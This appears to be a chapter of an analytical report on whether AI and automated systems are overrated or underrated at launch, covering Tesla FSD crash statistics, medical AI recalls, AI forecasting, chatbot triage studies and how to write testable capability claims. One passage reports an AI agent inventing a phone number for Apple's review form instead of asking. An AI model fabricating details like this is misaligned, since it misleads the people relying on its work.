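Suppose that ordinary cars have ten tow-away crashes over some distance, and that three of these inflate an airbag. If Teslas have one airbag crash over the same distance, Tesla's method makes them look ten times safer, because it compares their airbag crashes with ordinary cars' tow-away crashes. Counting only airbag crashes for both groups makes Teslas look three times safer.

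Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, compared like with like using the real data, which included airbag crashes for all cars. He found that Teslas using driver assistance travelled about three times as far between airbag crashes as the average car, and two other researchers checked his calculation. Benedetti cautioned that this did not mean FSD was three times safer than the average driver, because the comparison had other flaws.

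One of them is age. The average Tesla was 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars from nearly all makers have safety features that older ones lack. The figures in *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence for European regulators, suggest how much this could matter. They compare FSD in North America with people driving two kinds of Tesla by hand: early models without features such as automatic emergency braking, and newer models with them. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

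| Type of road | FSD against older Teslas: fewer major collisions per mile | FSD against newer Teslas | Newer against older Teslas, both driven by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main through roads | 90% | 69% | 68% |
| Busy urban roads | 74% | 50% | 48% |
| Local streets | 71% | 40% | 52% |

On main through roads, FSD had a tenth as many major collisions as the older Teslas, but about a third as many as the newer ones. People driving the newer cars by hand had between a third and a half as many as people driving the older ones.

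Tesla considers its older cars the best proxy for the average vehicle on the road. If so, correcting for age would divide Benedetti's threefold advantage by two or three, leaving it at 1.5-fold at most and possibly eliminating it. This estimate is rough because owners of old Teslas may drive differently from other people, and other makes of car differ from Teslas in more than age.

The type of road also affects crash rates. In 2025, 63% of FSD's miles in North America were on highways, compared with 46% for newer Teslas driven by hand. Suppose that cars have 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads, whoever is driving. FSD would then have 1.06 crashes per million miles and manual driving 1.31, so FSD would look 19% safer even though it prevented no crashes.

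Tesla's original figure was even more biased in this way because it included Autopilot, which is meant only for highways. In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot and lowered its claim to about a sevenfold difference, or 85% fewer crashes, but it kept the comparison with tow-away crashes. If correcting that comparison reduces the new claim by as much as the old one, the difference falls to about twofold.

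Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on within the five seconds before it. NHTSA requires carmakers to report a crash if a driver-assistance system was on within the previous 30 seconds. If FSD steers into a dangerous situation and the driver takes control ten seconds before impact, Tesla leaves the crash out of FSD's record. But the 30-second window includes some crashes that are entirely the driver's fault.

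Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure an attentive driver with FSD against a driver without it, so it could not show how safe the car would be with nobody watching. Yet Musk told shareholders at the November meeting that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while FSD drove, and that it would look at the safety statistics before allowing it. Six months later, Tesla had not allowed it.

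### Tesla's defence

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but on its website it argues that tow-away crashes are the closest match among the federal sources to its own major collisions. NHTSA's main sample of police-reported crashes consists mostly of minor ones, with 71.7% involving only property damage, and its database of fatal crashes covers only the most severe. This explains why Tesla rejected those two sources, but not why it ignored the airbag crashes recorded in the source it chose.

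Tesla also concedes that its estimate of the US average could be too high or too low. For example, people do not report some crashes to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. But Tesla considers the comparison with its own manually driven cars more direct and valid, and says that the comparison with the US average only reinforces the result.

The comparison within Tesla's fleet is much better because it uses the same definition of a crash on both sides, compares cars with similar safety features and gives separate figures for each type of road. Compared with newer Teslas, FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions. That would be a substantial benefit, but it is 1.7 to 3.2 times fewer collisions, not seven or ten times fewer.

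Some of that benefit may come from when people choose to use FSD. Tesla states in its European evidence that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and that the results are associations, not causal estimates. A driver who turns FSD off in heavy snow, for example, moves the riskiest miles into the manual group. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, dismisses Tesla's November figures as marketing from which "we can conclude nothing useful". That is fair for the comparison with the average American car, but too harsh for the comparison within Tesla's own fleet.

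Critics can misuse crash data as well. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* reports the most driver-assistance crashes Tesla has logged in a month. By Tesla's figures, however, FSD's mileage on its newest hardware grew about 4.5-fold from 2024 to 2025. At that pace, crashes could triple in a year while crashes per mile fell by a third.

### The Dutch approval

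On 10 April 2026 RDW became the first European authority to approve FSD. The system needed an exemption because it breaks some of the rules for driver assistance. For example, it can start a manoeuvre by itself without prompting the driver to hold the wheel, and exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

Tesla sent RDW a link to its American safety report in November 2024, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*. RDW said that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and had done its own tests. Alvarez (2026) stresses this in Tesla's defence in *No, Reuters, Tesla FSD Supervised's safety is not "misleading"*, and adds that the European version of FSD differs from the American one. So the flaws in Tesla's American statistics are not evidence that the Dutch decision was wrong.

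RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, describes an assessment that lasted more than 18 months. RDW made over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, in more than 3,000 hours. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that test cars had driven in Europe, after checking how Tesla had collected the data. It compared the test cars with the newest Teslas without FSD, which avoids the age mismatch that inflated the American figure.

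RDW has not published the results, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. Within a week of the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, had asked for the evidence. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) cites American research that found no convincing evidence that such systems prevent more crashes than automatic braking and similar features already do. ETSC also asked how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would come to rely too much on the system over weeks or months.

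RDW's main conclusion was that using the system "correctly" makes a positive contribution to road safety, so it depends on how drivers use the system. Cameras in the car check that the driver is watching the road, which makes correct use more likely. But test runs by professionals are weak evidence of how a customer will behave after six months without an incident.

RDW also weakened its claim about FSD. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it strictly monitors the driver. In a later explanation, RDW said FSD was "at least as safe as" other systems. That is closer to what an exemption requires, but many people will have read only the first claim.

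Tests on this scale can reveal common faults but not rare ones. Tesla reports that its test drivers covered 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision due to FSD's performance. A fleet that averaged one major collision per million miles, roughly the rate in the Autosteer data, would have a 45% chance of driving that far without one.

By the time of RDW's explanation, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with the system available, without what RDW calls "relevant incidents". Alvarez cites Tesla data that show three collisions in 23 million kilometres. Both may be true, depending on what counts as relevant. Even if nobody died over the 24 million kilometres, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 20 deaths per 100 million miles, about 18 times the American rate in 2013.

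RDW is still monitoring the system. It requires Tesla to report every month instead of every year, and can investigate further or impose measures on the company. In November it approved Tesla's request to change how far the software can exceed speed limits. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports the new margin, which lowers the maximum in a 50 km/h zone from 75 km/h to 55. Few people who heard in April that RDW had approved the system would have guessed that it could drive at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

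Nearly a dozen other countries have since relied on the Dutch decision, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population, and the responsible committee may vote on 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) notes that the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, which implies less capability than its earlier name.

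A dozen approvals provide much less evidence than a dozen tests if most of the authorities relied on RDW's work. Some make their own checks. Traficom (2026), the Finnish authority, started from the Dutch approval but is assessing the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions. A Greek regulator, by contrast, justified its plans with data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a large drop in accidents. The Greek transport ministry would not tell Reuters whether these were Tesla's figures.

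### Recalls of medical AI

Recalls of medical devices give some idea of how often clearance misses a problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) in 182 events. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 of the events.

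Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) happened within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Some devices had many recall events, and only 3.4% of AI devices had one within that first year.

The comparison with other devices may also exaggerate how early the problems appear. A device that the FDA cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its third year, so a sample with many new devices will contain mostly early recalls. The researchers' survival analysis adjusts for this and still finds that first recalls are more frequent soon after clearance. It implies that about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, 1.6% a year over the next two years, and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

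Lee and colleagues also searched the FDA's public summaries for each device's clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or their data. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, about 10% of the others would.

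This link does not prove that missing validation causes recalls. Some companies may have tested their devices without the public summary mentioning it. A company that skips validation may also be careless in other ways, in which case a trial would reveal faults in its devices without making the company more careful. Popular devices also have more users who can notice a fault, so recalls partly depend on how widely hospitals use a device, which the study did not adjust for.

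Recalls are also an incomplete measure of overestimation. They miss software updates that companies did not label as recalls, as well as devices that work as designed but do not help patients, which was the main problem with the early mammography software described above. So although only 6.3% of devices were recalled, some of the other 94% may not perform as their makers claim.

### Data, time and pressure

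Certifiers accept weak evidence partly because the makers hold the data. NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain driver-assistance crashes, but not how many miles the cars have driven. Two US senators pointed out in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that the agency therefore cannot check a claim such as "ten times safer". They also complained that Tesla redacts most details of its crashes as confidential, and that a crash severe enough to destroy a car's communications may never appear in Tesla's own records.

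NHTSA says it collects the reports as an early warning of defects, not to compare companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* accepts that such data can be useful for that purpose and still unfit for comparisons. It also describes a dilemma in making better comparisons. A good evaluation often needs help from the company that operates the system, which usually has the most complete records of mileage and failures, but that company has an interest in the result.

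When nobody is responsible for checking a claim, people can take officials' silence as approval. NHTSA referred Reuters' questions about Tesla's safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026) reports that NHTSA later told Reuters it was reviewing a letter senators had sent in June.

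Certifiers are also short of time. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year. If each took 3,000 hours of testing, as FSD's did, RDW would need more than 80,000 full-time testers. Most approvals are for much simpler products, but an authority with this workload still has to trust most of what manufacturers submit and run its own tests in only a few cases.

Certifiers also face pressure to decide quickly. Tesla has called European approval of FSD key to its sales growth there. Its customers wrote to regulators in several countries to demand quick approval, often citing the company's statistics. One told the Norwegian authority that FSD could reduce accidents by up to 90%. An official replied that Tesla had produced the figures itself and that they were hard to reconcile with official accident statistics.

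Investors may add to the pressure. In the recall study, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors might push these companies to launch sooner, but call for further study. Publicly traded companies may also have more recalls because they sell more units and are better at detecting faults.

### The cost of waiting

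A certifier can also cause deaths by waiting for strong evidence. At the 2013 American death rate, human drivers cause 1,090 deaths per 100 billion miles. If a new system would cause 20% fewer and could take over that many miles a year, each year of delay would lead to 218 more deaths. These deaths are easy to overlook, because nobody can say which of the victims the system would have saved.

Certifiers who wait for stronger evidence may not get it. Showing that a self-driving car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles, as explained above, and no test fleet drives that far. Certifiers have to allow the car on the road before anyone can measure its effect on deaths.

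Early approval can be right even if the system will probably turn out to be worse than what it replaces. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a driving system would cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers and a 60% chance that it would cause 20% more, a difference of 218 deaths a year either way, and that a year of use will show which. If the certifier withdraws a bad system after that year and keeps a good one for ten years, approval saves about 740 lives on average (0.4 × 218 × 10 − 0.6 × 218). A smaller first release would provide the same evidence with fewer deaths if the system proved to be worse.

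The argument only works if the certifier receives usable data and acts on them. The FDA approved mammography software in 1998, but the first large study of it in ordinary practice came nine years later, when American radiologists were already using it widely. NHTSA had Tesla's mileage data in 2017 but misread them. An approval that nobody reviews has the risks of an early decision without the main benefit, the chance to correct it.

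The argument for certifying quickly also depends on how safe the system is, and the certifier may have only the maker's figure for that. If FSD had a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers, delaying it for a year in which it would have driven 100 billion miles would lead to 981 more deaths. If it had 20% fewer, the delay would lead to 218. A maker that chooses a flattering comparison therefore exaggerates both the safety of its product and the harm a certifier would do by asking for better evidence.

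## The opposite error: when new systems are underrated

A certifier who assumes that every new system is overrated will sometimes delay a good one. The assumption is only reasonable if overestimation is systematic, so that errors average above zero across many launches. The case for systematic overestimation has three premises:

1. In the documented cases, launch claims exceeded later results.
2. The documented cases are typical of launches in general.
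3. Developers, certifiers and users err in the same direction.

If the documented claims were too high and the documented cases are typical, then claims made at launch are too high on average. If the premise about developers, certifiers and users also holds, then people overrate new systems on average too.

Most documented claims were too high, including Epic's for its first sepsis model and Tesla's "ten times safer". But Epic's figures for its second model held up at four health systems, and an outside study of Waymo's robotaxis found about the same fall in injury crashes as the company reports.

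The weakest premise is that these cases are typical. Researchers and journalists have more reason to investigate a product that disappoints than one that works as advertised, and nobody keeps a register of launch claims from which to draw a fair sample. Suppose companies launch 1,000 systems, and people overrate half and underrate the other half by the same amount. If researchers write about 30% of the overrated systems (150) and 5% of the underrated ones (25), overrated systems will make up 86% of the published cases, even though the average error was zero.

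Researchers who register a study in advance, as those who tested the legal research tools did, find it harder to hide an unexpected result. But they may still have picked the product because its claims looked doubtful.

It is only partly true that developers, certifiers and users all overrate new systems. Developers have commercial reasons to claim too much, and certifiers and users often rely on developers' figures, so their three overestimates may be a single error repeated. When users judge for themselves, they don't always expect too much. In the experiment with school maths problems, people's average prediction of ChatGPT's score was almost exactly right, although they overrated it on the easy problems.

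### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasting tournaments avoid part of the selection problem, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included experts on the topics and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

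Both groups underrated progress in AI. They gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

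Although the forecasters underrated some new technology, they overrated machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes removed and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

The four AI results are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be. Language models improved at many things at once, so a forecaster who underrated that general improvement would have been wrong on all four questions.

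Later forecasters did better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores AI would reach by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
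| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests, based on the forecasters' comments, that some had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people about cyberattacks, which was a mistake about what companies would report rather than what AI could do.

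The forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was too high partly because the faulty problems described earlier made scores much above 84% hard to reach.

These forecasters were not typical of the public. Most came through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, which ran the survey. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Yet they predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined annualised revenue of only $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Enthusiasts can also expect too much of the technology. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of the project's staff made their least accurate forecasts on RE-Bench, where they had predicted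 faster progress than occurred.

Open Philanthropy (2023) tested for systematic error more directly, using 69 resolved questions about AI from the forecasting website Metaculus. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should fall evenly across the range that forecasters thought possible, from the lowest percentile to the highest. Over all the questions, they did. But forecasters underrated progress on benchmarks and overrated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overrated economic indicators, though chance could explain that. The analyst doubted that some of these measures had much to do with AI, since many of the supercomputers in the questions mostly run other kinds of calculation.

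None of these forecasts is a launch claim, but they do show that even well-informed people don't always expect too much of AI.

### The ChatGPT Health dispute

A test can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. The next month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the system had recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies.

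The researchers wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each in 16 ways, for instance by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department. The researchers instructed it to use only the information in the message and to choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question first.

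The 51.6% comes from 33 of 64 responses, but those responses cover only two illnesses, each presented both with and without test results.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a separate analysis) | 128 | 0 |

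If the researchers had counted all six emergencies together, the rate would have been 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the researchers did not choose the illnesses to match those that users have.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Healthcare Brew (2026) also quotes OpenAI's statement that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". However, Ramaswamy and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it designed the product to recommend how urgently people should see a clinician, and their study tested those recommendations.

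Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested whether having to answer with a letter had caused the errors (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they used other leading models. They began with an asthma case of their own. Three of the five models each chose the emergency department in at most 6 of 25 attempts when they had to answer with a letter, but in all 25 when they could answer freely. The other two, both Claude models, were right every time in both formats.

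An early version of the paper concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. The researchers then ran six models on Ramaswamy and colleagues' own descriptions, and the effect reversed. The table shows the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original instructions | 17% |
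| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 21% |

In the rewritten cases, every free-text answer counted as an error told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no letter for that, so the language models marking the answers put them under C. Many of the answers also gave conditional advice. A typical reply to the ketoacidosis case without test results told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them.

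Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They now conclude only that the measured error rate depends heavily on the format. Because the models gave new answers in each format, the researchers cannot tell how much of the difference came from the advice and how much from the marking.

The two groups also disagree about how urgent the asthma case was. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treatment in such cases, and the three doctors who set their correct answers had largely agreed with each other. A doctor working with Fraile Navarro did not consider the asthma case a clear emergency because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, so the 51.6% figure depends largely on who is right about this patient.

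The forced choice cannot explain every failure. In one case, a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. With the same answer format, a banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses when his message contained no test results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal results.

Conversation might not help real patients as much as OpenAI's objection implies. Ranji's *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* compares the study with the British trial described above, in which people did talk to chatbots and chose the right course of action less often than the models did alone. That trial used older models, so its results may not apply to ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the model can ask questions and gets answers that researchers wrote in advance.

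Tests of other models have found lower error rates. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covered breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. These rates of 8% to 22% come from different cases, so they cannot replace the 51.6% figure, but they are further evidence that 51.6% is not typical of chatbots. Users may find the remaining errors hard to notice. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) records 23 answers that under-triaged an emergency, all given with high stated confidence.

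### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers can also underrate a system by marking correct answers wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from experts in each field. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, solved 49.

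At first the researchers thought the model had failed several more problems. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, the model's answer was right in every case.

Faulty answer keys distort the results of strong models most. Suppose that 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, and that a model gets a mark only when both it and the key are right. A model that solves half of the problems will score 47%, and the faulty key will account for only 3 of the 53 points it loses. A model that solves 98% will score about 92%, and the key will account for about 6 of the 8 points it loses. The second model will appear to fail 8% of the time, four times its true failure rate of 2%.

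Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. In this case the bias is probably small, because the answers were numbers that are hard to guess, so a model would rarely make the same mistake as the expert and be wrongly marked correct.

The one remaining failure was a problem whose intended solution relied partly on a play on the terms in the question. Chandra and colleagues nevertheless warn against treating 98% as a measure of research ability. Before solving a problem, a physicist has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, AI agents focus on uninteresting details when asked for new problems, and are poor at switching to a simpler problem when the original proves too hard. They present these as impressions they could not quantify.

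### Ability found after release

Users often get better results from a model after its release, even if its developer changes nothing. They learn which instructions work, connect it to other software, and allow more time or money for each task. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an instruction telling models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient needed care. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant gave an acceptable answer in 90% of cases, compared with 74% to 87% in the four main formats. They ran this version only once, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

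Kapoor and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks miss such ability. An agent may fail because a website requires proof that it is human or because it reaches a limit on requests, and with hundreds of tasks, nobody can step in to help. Ambitious attempts are also too expensive to repeat hundreds of times in a benchmark. Anthropic, for example, spent about $20,000 having agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run.

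The iPhone app experiment shows how much the rules of a test matter. The agent needed human help five times. Four of these were unrelated to its ability, because either Apple's rules required a person or the software running the agent had crashed. The fifth time, the agent had forgotten where to find its login details. A benchmark that allowed no help would have recorded a failure, although the agent could do almost all of the work.

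In the same run, the agent also made mistakes that the successful result would have hidden. It invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its picture in the App Store had obvious formatting errors. Someone who looked only at the result would have learned that agents can publish apps, but might have trusted the next agent too much.

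Because users improve, a launch claim can be too high at first and too low later. Suppose a company claims that its assistant completes 70% of tasks. New customers complete 60% with it, and a year later, with better instructions and tools, they complete 75%. The claim was 10 points too high at launch and 5 points too low a year later. But a customer who never learns the better methods stays at 60%, so the 75% figure applies only to skilled users.

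### Losing confidence after an error

People who see a system fail may stop using it even when it is better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five studies that used simple statistical models.

In the first study, participants read the applications of real business students and predicted how well each had done compared with their classmates. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. Before the main task, one group practised and saw how accurate their own predictions were, another saw how accurate the statistical model was, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. They would have earned $1.78 on average with the model and $1.38 with their own predictions.

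People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had seen none. This was true even of those who had watched the model beat the human, who made up 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions across the five studies. The effect also appeared in another study, in which people predicted how many airline passengers each US state had and made errors nearly twice as large as the model's.

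In the first study, participants who had seen no predictions were more confident in the model than in themselves, with ratings of 3.04 and 2.70 on a five-point scale. Those who had seen only the model's predictions rated their confidence in it at 2.49. Some of that drop may have been sensible if they had expected a nearly perfect model, but they overcorrected and chose the less accurate forecaster. A buyer can make both errors with the same product, first by expecting too much of it and then by abandoning it after a few visible mistakes.

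Aversion to AI now seems weaker than this experiment might suggest. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years.

People's reactions also depend on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies, which found that people preferred AI only if they thought that it was more capable than a person and that the task did not need personal attention. They were more willing to use it for fraud detection than for therapy. Robots drew the most negative reactions in one of the two reviews, but more favourable reactions than other algorithms in the other.

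Such preferences are imperfect evidence that people underrate a system. A patient who chooses a human therapist may believe the software is just as accurate but still want to talk to a person.

### High ceilings and low floors

One way to reconcile the evidence is that people underrate how fast AI is improving and the best that a system can do, but overrate how reliably the product they are using works. They could do this even if they judge its average performance correctly.

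Suppose a system succeeds in 70% of attempts at a task, and its failures occur at random. In five attempts, it will succeed at least once 99.8% of the time and all five times only 17% of the time. Someone who thinks a system either can or cannot do a task might put both chances at 70%. That person would underestimate the chance of at least one success by 30 points and overestimate the chance of five successes by 53, even though 70% is right for a single attempt.

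Several findings fit this explanation. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models could answer every question in at least one of several attempts but were much less reliable across attempts. The iPhone app experiment combined a surprising success with careless mistakes. Forecasters underrated benchmark progress in 2022, while many drivers surveyed that year treated their partly automated cars as self-driving. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel making the related point that models become "more impressive" at the pace optimists predict but "more useful" more slowly.

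Much of this evidence shows only that systems perform well at their best and badly at their worst, not that people misjudge either. Chandra and colleagues, for example, did not ask physicists beforehand how many problems they expected GPT-6 Astra to solve. The tournament recorded beliefs about future scores and the driver survey recorded beliefs about current products, but they covered different people and different systems.

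Other findings don't fit this explanation well. Forecasters overrated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Participants in Dietvorst's experiments underrated a model whose results they had just seen, and programmers in the Copilot trial underestimated how much time they had saved. In METR's first trial, programmers misjudged AI's average effect on their speed as well as its reliability.

Customers spent nearly twice as much as forecasters expected. If they did so because the products were useful, the forecasters underrated usefulness as well as test scores, but the extra revenue is a sign of overestimation if customers paid because they expected too much.

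The explanation can also be made to fit almost any result after the fact, since a success can be attributed to an underrated ceiling and a failure to an overrated floor. To test it, researchers would have to record what people expect of a system's ceiling and floor before showing them the results.

### Data that would decide

A decisive dataset would start with a list of all AI products launched in one field over a fixed period, such as medical software in one year. Researchers would draw a random sample before anyone knew how the products would turn out. For each product, they would record the developer's claim and ask certifiers and users what they expected.

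A modest sample would be enough. If errors have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and average 5 points above zero, about 71 independent launches would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if many products came from the same company or used the same underlying model, because their errors would be similar.

Users would then attempt each task five times, and the researchers would compare expectations with how often a single attempt succeeded, how often at least one of the five did, and how often all five did.

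| Average error in expectations | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Too high for a single attempt | People systematically overrate new systems |
| About right for a single attempt, too low for one success in five, too high for five in five | People treat AI as more consistent than it is |
| About right for all three | The documented failures are not typical |
| Too low for a single attempt | People systematically underrate new systems |

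Researchers would have to repeat the launch test a year later on the original version, to measure what users had learned, and on the current version, to measure what the developer had improved. Asking people at launch to predict how the later version will perform would show whether they also underestimate how much the system will improve. The sample would have to include products that companies withdrew during that year, because leaving them out would remove many of the worst overestimates.

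## How to state and score a calibrated capability claim

A launch claim is testable only if some possible result would prove it wrong. Advertising slogans rarely meet this condition, and AI research often doesn't either. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) observes that successful results in the field usually come from trying things out, not from confirming a prediction made beforehand. A calibrated capability claim is a prediction made in advance, with a stated confidence that matches how often the developer's claims hold.

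### What a testable claim contains

Suppose a company launches an assistant for online shops with the slogan "Answers customer emails as well as your best staff". The company, the slogan and all the figures here are invented. The company could turn the slogan into a claim that a shop can test:

| Part of the claim | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Tasks and users | Emails in English about orders, deliveries and refunds, from customers of online shops |
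| Software version | 2.3, with default settings |
| Number of trials | 1,200 emails, 100 from each of 12 shops that played no part in development |
| Scoring rule | An answer passes if an experienced employee, who does not know who wrote it, would send it unchanged |
| Comparator | The shops' own staff, whose answers to the same emails passed 88% of the time |
| Human supervision | None: the assistant sends its answers without review |
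| Expected result | 82% at a new shop that scores 100 emails in the first three months, with a 90% interval from 71% to 93% |
| Severe failures | None in the 1,200 trials (wrong refunds, or answers that reveal another customer's data), so at most 1 in 400 answers at 95% confidence |

Writing out the claim shows that the slogan was false, because even the shops' ordinary staff did better than the assistant. The bound on severe failures comes from the rule of three. A shop that receives 2,000 emails a day could still have up to five severe failures a day, so it might want an employee to approve refunds. The company should also publish pass rates for each type of email, so that each shop can weight them by the mix it receives.

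The scoring rule can determine whether a test shows a newer model's improvement over an older one. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct option per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder rule that required models to pick all the correct options, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

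If people or other models mark the answers, the developer should also report how well the markers agree beyond chance. Two markers who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If real markers with the same pass rates agree on 85% of answers, they score only 0.17, because their agreement is a sixth of the way from chance to perfect. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a similar scale when the marks are used to decide whether to deploy a system. Caban chose 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, partly to illustrate common faults, and 26 of them reported no such statistic. The share in the whole field may be lower.

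The claim covers only version 2.3. If the company replaces the underlying model, it has to repeat the test or withdraw the claim. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) also recommends tying evaluations to a fixed version.

How good a result has to be depends on how much human supervision the system will have. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance on benchmark tests from NIST, the US standards institute, argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for helping a person but not for working alone.

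### What the interval has to cover

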